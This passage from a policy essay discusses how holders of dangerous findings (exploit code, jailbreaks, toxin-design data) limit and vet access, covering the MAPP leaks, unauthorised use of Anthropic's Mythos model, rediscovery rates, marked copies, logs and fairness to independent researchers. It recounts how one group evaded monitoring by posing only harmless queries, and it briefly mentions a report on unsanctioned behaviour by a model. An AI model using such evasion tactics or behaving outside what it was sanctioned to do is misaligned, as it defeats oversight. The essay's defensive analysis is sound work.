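This is about as close to proof as the public gets in such cases, but Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. SecurityWeek could not reach DPTech, and the firm's motive remained unknown. An employee may have posted the code on purpose, or DPTech may have handled it so badly that someone else could. Either would be the same breach of contract, but the remedies would differ, because stricter vetting of staff would not stop a hacker from stealing poorly protected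 code.

The 2025 case is much less certain. That July, hackers attacked organisations through flaws that Microsoft had not fully repaired in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft had warned MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the attacks began as early as 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*.

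The dates are suspicious, but other explanations fit them. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so anyone who followed the contest could know that an attack on SharePoint was possible, and skilled hackers may have looked for it themselves. Or someone may have stolen the details from one of the few parties that had known them since May. Microsoft investigated whether a leak had led to the attacks, but it does not seem to have published a conclusion or named a culprit.

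Microsoft changed its early-warning programme anyway. The new limits cover partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These partners now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

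Microsoft can apply the new rule without proving that anybody leaked. An honest company in such a country may have to hand the details to its government, whatever it has promised Microsoft, and NDAs usually excuse disclosures that the law requires. The drawback is that Microsoft treats firms nobody suspects the same as firms it might have reason to suspect, and their customers may get protection later. Giving these partners less detail seems fairer than expelling them, and a holder of AI findings could do the same with a recipient it only partly trusts.

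Releasing only a written description of a flaw may not hold attackers back for much longer. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic engineers, some with no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working attack code by morning. They didn't have to describe a flaw to the model, so someone with a similar model and a good description would have an easier job.

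Microsoft's vulnerability-sharing program, MAPP, has survived one proven leak and later suspicions of others, probably because the information it shares is sensitive only briefly. Once an update is out, attackers can work out the flaw from it, so the code that leaked in 2012 saved them a few days of work at most. The same may be true of a jailbreak that the developer fixes promptly, but MAPP's survival should not reassure a custodian of Microsoft's protein files, which may stay dangerous for much longer.

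### A contractor outside the vetting

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said only selected organisations would get access. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The forum users also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

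The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them, according to the Bloomberg extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The group guessed where the new model was from Anthropic's habits with older ones, which they knew about partly from a data breach at Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models. Mercor's attackers had exploited a weakness in a widely shared open-source tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

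Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and that it had detected no breach beyond those systems and no damage to its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It did not publicly confirm how the group got in, or the source's claim that the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

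If Bloomberg's source was right, the access lasted at least two weeks. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez relayed a report that the group still had it. When the story broke, it was not clear which vendor was involved, according to Jungco (2026) in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not seem to have published an end date or the results of its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else got in the same way.

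The group reportedly did no hacking. Its members built simple websites and avoided questions about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. That is reassuring about these people, but it also suggests how a more dangerous group could have stayed hidden. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had noticed them before Bloomberg's report.

Contractors could expose findings as well as models. AI companies commonly hire outside firms to test models, and those firms may hold the prompts they tried and the answers they received. If a holder vets 20 researchers but lets a contractor's staff open the same folder, more than 20 people have access. The holder should count everyone who can open the folder, including system administrators and the staff of any company that stores it.

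People with permission to use one thing can also sometimes use that access to reach another. The contractor apparently had a good reason to use some of Anthropic's models but no approval to use Mythos. Similarly, a scientist approved for one dataset may be able to open another if the same password protects both. A holder can prevent this by giving separate permission for each finding. It should also avoid predictable links and file names, although a guessed name does no harm if the system still checks who is asking.

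Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it knew how they had got in, because Mythos runs on computers that the company or its partners control. An organisation cannot take back a finding after it leaks, but it can keep its files off the internet from the start. That is hardly possible for a model that 200 organisations use every day.

### Rediscovery

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, measured how often people find software flaws that somebody else already knows about. It examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, along with working attack code, and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection each year. On average, a flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years.

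Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure in their Harvard paper *Taking Stock*. They looked at more than 4,300 flaws in four widely used software projects, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15% to 20% of them were found independently by at least two people within a year.

The two estimates probably differ partly because the teams worked from different data. Many people search browsers for flaws, and browser projects keep records when two people report the same one. The RAND flaws had been chosen for use in attacks, so they may have been harder to find. Neither team could count rediscoveries by attackers who kept quiet, so the real rates may have been higher than both estimates.

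AI models that look for flaws should raise these rates of rediscovery. A rival's model that can find six in ten of the flaws in a program will, on average, find six in ten of the ones you are keeping secret. Models trained on similar material may also look in the same places, which would increase the overlap further. But software may contain so many flaws that even very good models rarely find the same ones. Anthropic says Mythos Preview alone found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May 2026, but nobody knows what share of the total that was.

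There is little direct evidence from 2026 on how easily other models can rediscover restricted findings. Tom's Hardware reports that older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, though more slowly and perhaps less well, but it gives no rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic said a reported jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its product, and a model may find known flaws partly because it has read about them. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. That flaw might not have stayed undiscovered after the release of several similar models.

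Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 measurements with AI models doing the searching. Starting would not be hard, because software maintainers already notice when two reports describe the same flaw and could publish the share of AI-found reports that are duplicates.

The holder of a restricted finding can calculate the risk from different rates of rediscovery. The table assumes that the chance of rediscovery is spread evenly over the year. The last column shows how many recipients, each with a 1% yearly chance of leaking, would together create the same risk as rediscovery.

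| Rediscovered within a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Recipients who create the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (the RAND estimate) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6 |
| 20% (the top of the Harvard range) | 1.8% | 5.4% | 22 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% | 69 |
| 90% | 17% | 43% | 229 |

At the RAND rate of rediscovery, a finding shared with seven people is already more likely to leak than to be rediscovered. At a 50% rate, the holder could tell nearly 70 people before a leak became more likely. So if AI makes rediscovery common, holders gain less from strict secrecy and should tell more defenders, and sooner.

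Faster rediscovery also makes delay riskier. By early November 2026 Anthropic had reported about 4,460 flaws that, as far as it knew, still had no patch. If all of them stayed unpatched for a year, other people would find about 250 at the RAND rate and about 890 at a rate of 20%. These numbers support the shorter deadlines that Anthropic plans for 2027.

Nobody has measured how often jailbreaks are rediscovered either, and it is less clear what would count as rediscovery. Two researchers are unlikely to write the same prompt, but a different prompt may work equally well for an attacker. Testers have found universal jailbreaks quickly and in large numbers, so skilled attackers can probably replace almost any jailbreak that a holder keeps secret. Secrecy still keeps the prompt from unskilled attackers, who could only copy it.

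Restricting access to Microsoft's protein files gives partial protection. The published study shows that design tools can disguise a toxin from screening software, and a skilled team could try to repeat the work from that alone. But the team would have to redo months of work and then get past screening software that companies have since improved.

### Marked copies

Contracts deter leaks only when the holder of the findings has a good chance of tracing a leak. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy improves that chance. A holder might pick nine places in a report where either of two phrasings would do, which allows 512 combinations, enough to give each of 500 people a unique copy. If the text appears online, the holder can compare its phrasings with the records to find out whose copy it was. The markers in the 2012 Windows code pointed to Microsoft's programme, but it is not publicly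 known whether they also identified DPTech.

Small differences in wording can mark each recipient's copy and help identify a leaker, but a leaker who rewrites the text destroys most of these marks. Two recipients can also compare their copies and mix the phrasings. Extra marks make this harder, but a short jailbreak has little room for them, and changing a few words may stop it from working, so the holder would have to test every version. The usual trick of planting a small false detail in each copy is worse for scientific data, because an honest replicator might build on the error.

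A mark also shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If a hacker steals a file from a careful researcher's laptop, the marks will point to the researcher. A holder should treat a match as a reason to investigate, especially when it could end someone's career.

### Viewing without download

A holder can limit recipients to viewing a file by keeping it on its own computer and letting them read it there. This works well for large collections because nobody can memorise 2,000 pages of transcripts, and photographing them all from a screen would take hours and might attract attention.

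Short findings are hard to keep restricted because a recipient can photograph a jailbreak prompt or remember the idea behind it. The holder of the finding could make people read it in a supervised room without phones, but this would exclude researchers who live far away and would not stop readers from remembering what they read.

The method also gets in the way of honest work. Someone replicating a study has to run software on the data, which requires a secure environment like the one proposed for the upper Biosecurity Data Levels. A developer that needs a jailbreak to repair its own model has to copy it into its systems, and the method can't control that copy.

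### Splitting the material

A holder can divide a finding so that nobody has all of it. If 50 people each know the whole finding and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is 39%. If 25 people know one half and 25 know the other, each half has a 22% chance of leaking, and the chance that both leak is about 5%.

The chance that some part leaks is still 39%, so splitting a finding helps only if half of it is of little use to an attacker. That is plausible for a study made up of toxin sequences and the software that redesigned them, although a capable attacker might need only the sequences. Splitting a jailbreak prompt does not work, because half a prompt is useless to a criminal but also to the developer who must repair the model. It is better to separate the prompt from the harmful answers. Engineers who build filters may need both, but a statistician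 checking the success rate needs only the grades given to the answers.

Splitting a finding also makes mistakes harder to catch, as redaction did in the botulinum case, because people who each see only one piece may never notice that the pieces contradict each other.

### Logs

Recording who opened a file, and when, can narrow the search after a leak. If 500 people could have opened a transcript and the log shows that 12 did so in the month before it appeared online, the holder can start by talking to those 12. Logs can also give early warning, for example when someone who normally reads one file a week opens 300 in a night.

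Logs record only what happens on the systems that keep them, so once a recipient copies a prompt into their own notes, the holder can no longer track it. Each entry also identifies only the account used. If someone borrows a colleague's password, or a contractor's staff share one login, the entry looks normal but may name the wrong person.

The Mythos group reportedly evaded monitoring for suspicious behaviour by asking for simple websites, because they expected Anthropic to look for questions about hacking. Someone who steals a finding can be even harder to notice, because they need to open the file only once, as an honest reader would. To catch this, the holder must also check whether each reader had a reason to have access. A person can do that by hand every week for 20 approved readers, and would probably notice a stranger's name. With thousands of readers, as in Project Glasswing, the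 holder would have to rely on software to flag unusual names.

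## Who is left out

Stricter checks and shorter lists make leaks less likely, but they also exclude honest researchers, some kinds more often than others. This can happen even when the access rules never mention age, income or nationality.

### How neutral rules sort people

FaceBase, an American repository of research data on how the face develops, restricts some of its files, presumably to protect the people whose genetic data they contain. Its *Required Credentials to Submit a Request for Controlled-Access Data* requires applicants to be permanent employees at roughly the level of a professor or senior scientist. It explicitly excludes technicians, graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), who can use the data only if they work directly under a professor who applies. An official with the power to bind the institution must certify the request.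 The applicant, this official and the head of computing must be three different people, so a non-profit with a staff of two cannot apply, even if it would handle the data carefully.

Each requirement has a reason, since a professor will probably still be at the same university in three years and a university can pay if something goes wrong. But the requirements don't test whether an applicant is honest or would do anything useful with the data. If a custodian applied the same rules to jailbreaks, a graduate student who had found one herself could not apply to compare it with others.

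Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. In AI safety, requiring a track record disadvantages researchers who did their best work under a bounty NDA, because they cannot show it to the next holder of dangerous findings. Applications can also fail because the paperwork is in the wrong language, as Dutch researchers found when they sought TikTok data.

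Waiting for access is harder on researchers with short-term funding. *Request for Research Access*, the form scientists use to ask the research institute Biohub for permission to use restricted keywords or genetic sequences with its biology models, says a review may take up to 30 days. A 30-day wait would use up a third of a freelancer's three-month grant, while a professor with a permanent post could work on something else in the meantime.

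Several requirements that each exclude few people can together exclude many. Suppose there are six, covering employment, track record, type of account, country, language and waiting time, and each stops 20% of honest independent researchers but only 2% of honest professors. If failing one requirement is unrelated to failing another, about 89% of the professors (0.98⁶) get through, but only 26% of the independent researchers (0.8⁶). In practice the same people tend to fail several requirements, so the share of independent researchers who get through would be higher, though it could not exceed 80%.

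### Project Glasswing's invitations

Anthropic used a different method in April 2026, when it chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners. Most are large technology companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, or security firms such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the others include the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All 11 are American, and only the Linux Foundation is a non-profit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

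On 2 June the company announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company had invited them, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that it named neither the organisations nor the countries. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it could start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

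That is a reasonable way to decide whose software to protect first, and it doesn't depend on judging who is trustworthy. But it leaves out a town water company with 40,000 customers, and nearly every academic, since a professor who wants to test Anthropic's claims about the model usually has no widely used code to defend. Anthropic promised to prioritise open-source maintainers, safety testers and more infrastructure providers in later rounds. It also estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the first 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those who needed access.

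### The border

Ten days after the June expansion, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was left without it. She concluded that keeping access depended on the export rule and had little to do with merit. By 24 June the US government faced a lawsuit over the restriction, according to Hale (2026) in *'Way out of line'*.

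Two days later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The episode may have a lasting effect on vetting. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A holder that adopted such controls for findings would exclude people because of their nationality, whatever their track record or references.

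Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the next version, on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, which had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American bodies did get the model. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Some suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but this is unconfirmed and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an account of Financial Times reporting by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika. Anthropic had said that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The European Commission had complained in June that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

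Governments made the best-documented complaints. Small firms, open-source maintainers and academics had at least as much reason to object, but they have no ministry to complain for them, and their objections seem to be much less publicly documented.

### From invitation to application

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams less restricted versions of weaker models. People outside the original group could now apply for Mythos. Anthropic announced three tiers in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It tested how much each of the first two unlocks in Claude Opus 5.5, using ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations with five attempts at each. Help Net Security reported the results in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

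| Access | Who may apply | Expected wait | Attempts that succeeded, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Not needed | None | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | A few days | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | A few weeks | 34 |
| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids | Not given | Not reported |

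A maintainer working alone can now see what Anthropic's lowest tier requires and apply for it, which is much fairer to outsiders than invitation. The next tier requires proof that a business exists, secure sign-in methods and a Team or Enterprise subscription, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. OpenAI also closes the upper tier of Daybreak to individual applicants, so the two companies' rules are likely to shut out the same freelancers.

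The test results suggest what those freelancers lose. The model blocked 46 of the 50 attempts made with the permissions an individual can get, and none made with those of an approved organisation. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic ran the test itself and the tasks were attacks, which someone analysing malware or checking a reported flaw may seldom need to carry out.

Anthropic's early choices about whom to invite carried over into the top tier. Anthropic and the US government review new applicants together, but existing Glasswing members, including organisations invited in April, moved into the tier without new approval for the models they already used.

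Access widened further in November, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in the United States and abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Organisations could qualify through a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. At the end of the month, the company also opened the model to verified American public-sector teams through a government version of Amazon's cloud.

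### How many independent researchers get in

No survey seems to have measured how often independent researchers apply for access to restricted AI models or findings and don't get it. A useful survey would have to start from a list of people who do relevant work, including those who never applied. Company records miss people who read the requirements and decided not to apply. They would also list a researcher who applied five times as five applicants unless someone checked for duplicates.

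The available evidence is mostly rules and personal stories, like those Longpre and his co-authors gathered about suspended accounts. AppSec Santa (2026) published a practitioner's account of getting into Anthropic's original verification programme. Claude's filters blocked the author's analysis of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, but allowed the same work after approval. The author believed that Anthropic had weighed identity, published work and stated purpose. This one case shows that independent researchers can get access, but the author had public work to show, which a beginner might not have.

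Anthropic also runs a programme that gives outside researchers credits to use its models. If it approves a project, it puts the credits into one organisation's account and says the organisation can then share them among its researchers. That can help a small group with little money, but it doesn't give anyone access to restricted findings.

Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that it expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It has not published how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell whether the mistakes fall mostly on people without an institution.

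### What exclusion costs

One obvious loss is independent checking. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that the real total is probably at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico, and Anthropic chose which partners to survey. The claim may well be true, but sceptical academics could not have repeated the work during those months, and the partners had little reason to do it for them. When Anthropic left UK AISI out in September, it went one release without the government testers who had just published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. The timing alone doesn't show that the report influenced the decision.

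Insiders also gain an advantage over everyone else. The 33 organisations found an average of about 3,900 flaws each, mostly in their own systems, while Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 in total between April and October. The comparison is rough because the partners had their own staff to check results and controlled much more code. Still, a company with access could repair its products months before a small competitor could start looking for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), one analyst at Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the programme, reviewed eight working systems in 12 days. The firm said a larger team would otherwise have needed several months.

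Some of this benefit reaches outsiders, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer. But by October Glasswing had produced only about 9,300 patches for some 135,000 flaws, according to Punto Informatico, or roughly 7%. In the same week Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners and were also in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme by May, according to CyberScoop. All three sell security products, so smaller rivals had to compete with firms that had the best tools from both programmes.

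Excluding researchers can also cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. A researcher who has found a universal jailbreak still has it if developers refuse to deal with her. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she publishes it if a developer takes her report seriously, and a 10% chance if every developer ignores her. If publication would do $100 million of harm, ignoring her adds $8 million of expected harm. These figures are invented, and there is little evidence about how often researchers publish because they were ignored, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. A holder can therefore be strict about who may read other people's findings, but it should accept reports from anyone.

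### The case for a short list

Holders can fairly reply that every added recipient adds risk. A leak harms people who had no say in who was on the list, whether the holder added the leaker out of fairness or by mistake. Victims of an attack may also lose far more than the opportunity an honest researcher loses by being turned away.

The reply shows that adding people has a cost, which a holder can compare with the benefit. A simple test is to admit one more person if

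chance of contributing × value of the contribution > chance of leaking × harm from a leak.

Suppose a researcher has a 2% chance of making a contribution worth $10 million, such as a better filter, and a 0.1% chance of causing a leak that does $100 million of harm. The expected benefit of admitting her is $200,000 and the expected cost is $100,000, so the holder should admit her. These numbers are only illustrative, and changing any one of them could easily reverse the answer.

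| Assumption | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200,000 | $100,000 | Admit |
| The chance of a leak is 1% | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| A leak would do $1 billion of harm | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuse |
| The holder counts only $2 million of the contribution's value | $40,000 | $100,000 | Refuse |
| Half of the harm would happen anyway, through rediscovery | $200,000 | $50,000 | Admit |

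People dispute the leak rate because nobody has measured one. The holder of a finding might guess a rate of 0.1% for a professor and 1% for a stranger, and would admit the professor and refuse the stranger based on those guesses alone, even if both are equally careful.

The harm is even harder to estimate. The $100 million might represent a one in 10,000 chance that a leaked finding leads to an attack costing $1 trillion. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 would put the expected harm at $1 billion and refuse the same researcher. There is little evidence for either figure, and it is reasonable to lean towards caution when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

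The value of the contribution differs between the public and the company. If a researcher shows that a company's safety claim is wrong, the public gains and the company may lose money. A company that counted only the part of the contribution it could use, as in the fourth row, would refuse someone the public should want on the list. Holders also tend to hear about leaks but hardly ever about the discoveries that people they refused would have made. That probably makes them too strict, although a holder that never learned of a quiet leak would be too lenient.

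The test also limits the length of the list. Suppose the finding needs only one good contribution and only the first leak does harm. Each new recipient then adds less than the last, because somebody may already have done the work. With the original numbers, the benefit of adding a person exceeds the harm up to the 37th recipient and falls below it at the 38th. At that point the holder can refuse a perfectly trustworthy applicant without treating her unfairly.

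But the calculation assumes that all recipients are alike. If the first 30 are security engineers at large companies who use similar methods, the next engineer will mostly repeat their work, while an academic from another field may notice something they all missed. This is a reason to reserve a few places for outsiders on a short list.

### Sponsors, published rules and appeals

Holders can keep a list short and still make it depend less on job titles by accepting sponsors. At FaceBase, a postdoc who cannot apply for data can use it under a professor who takes responsibility. A testing non-profit or a training programme such as MATS could similarly sponsor an independent researcher by checking her identity, signing the agreement with the holder and providing a secure computer.

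A postdoc who relies on her professor's sponsorship may lose access to the data if they fall out. A sponsor is also blamed for a leak but gets little credit for a discovery, so it will tend to back only people it knows well. A holder could help by giving each sponsor a fixed number of places, say five, and withdrawing them if the sponsor supervises poorly. This would encourage sponsors to fill their places and to choose people carefully.

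Publishing the criteria has little downside. From Anthropic's tiers, a newcomer can learn that a record of reported flaws counts and work towards one, and a freelancer can see that there is no point in applying to the tier for organisations. Impostors can read the criteria too, but a holder can say plainly who is eligible while keeping its methods of spotting forged documents secret. Carter and Butchello want transparent criteria that platforms apply consistently, but they also relay calls for flexibility and for a human reviewer who can consider unusual cases. Consistency and flexibility conflict somewhat, since a flexible reviewer will treat similar people differently. Publishing short, anonymised reasons for the unusual decisions would help reconcile them.

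Appeals correct mistakes in applying a rule, but they do not help someone the rule itself excludes. A freelancer refused Red Team Access would lose her appeal because the company had followed its own policy. Her case needs to reach someone who can change that policy. Publishing acceptance rates by country and type of institution would help, because a very low rate for one group would prompt questions that a single refusal would not.

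An outside reviewer could make such decisions more impartial, depending on who the reviewer is. Anthropic's top tier already has one, the US government, but a government has its own reasons to prefer its own citizens. A panel with members from several countries, including at least one person who works outside any large institution, would be less likely to share one set of assumptions. It would also be slower, and its members would need vetting if they had to see the findings. They would not have to see them for most applications, because they would be judging the person and the project.

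### Help without a copy

A holder can sometimes help outsiders without adding them to the list. For the most dangerous biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello would drop their strictest check, proof of a specific project, for people who use the tool through the developer's own servers. These users would only have to show a legitimate reason, because they can do less damage when the developer can watch them and cut off access.

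Supervised viewing of a finding has a similar effect, though a reader can still remember a short prompt. Under the original assumptions, the holder would refuse a researcher it thought had a 1% chance of leaking. If supervision cut that chance to 0.1% but also halved her chance of contributing, because she couldn't work with the material freely, the expected benefit and cost of giving her access would both be $100,000, making the decision a toss-up.

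It is often better to test a researcher's work against a dangerous finding than to give her access to it. Someone who has built a filter against biological jailbreaks could submit it to a custodian, which would run its collection of prompts against the filter and return the percentage blocked. She would never see a prompt, so the custodian would hardly need to vet her. The custodian would have to limit how often anyone could submit, since an attacker could use repeated scores to learn what the collection contains.

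Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, already works roughly this way for software. The maintainers of an open-source project opt in, and the company scans their code for flaws for free with its strongest models. A volunteer whose project was unlikely to be invited to join Glasswing can get the scan results without having access to the models.

The arrangement suits questions that the researcher can state in advance. It is much worse for checking a developer's claims, because the developer or its custodian runs the test and reports the result. An outsider who suspects that the test itself is faulty has to see the material, and she can do that only if she is on the list.
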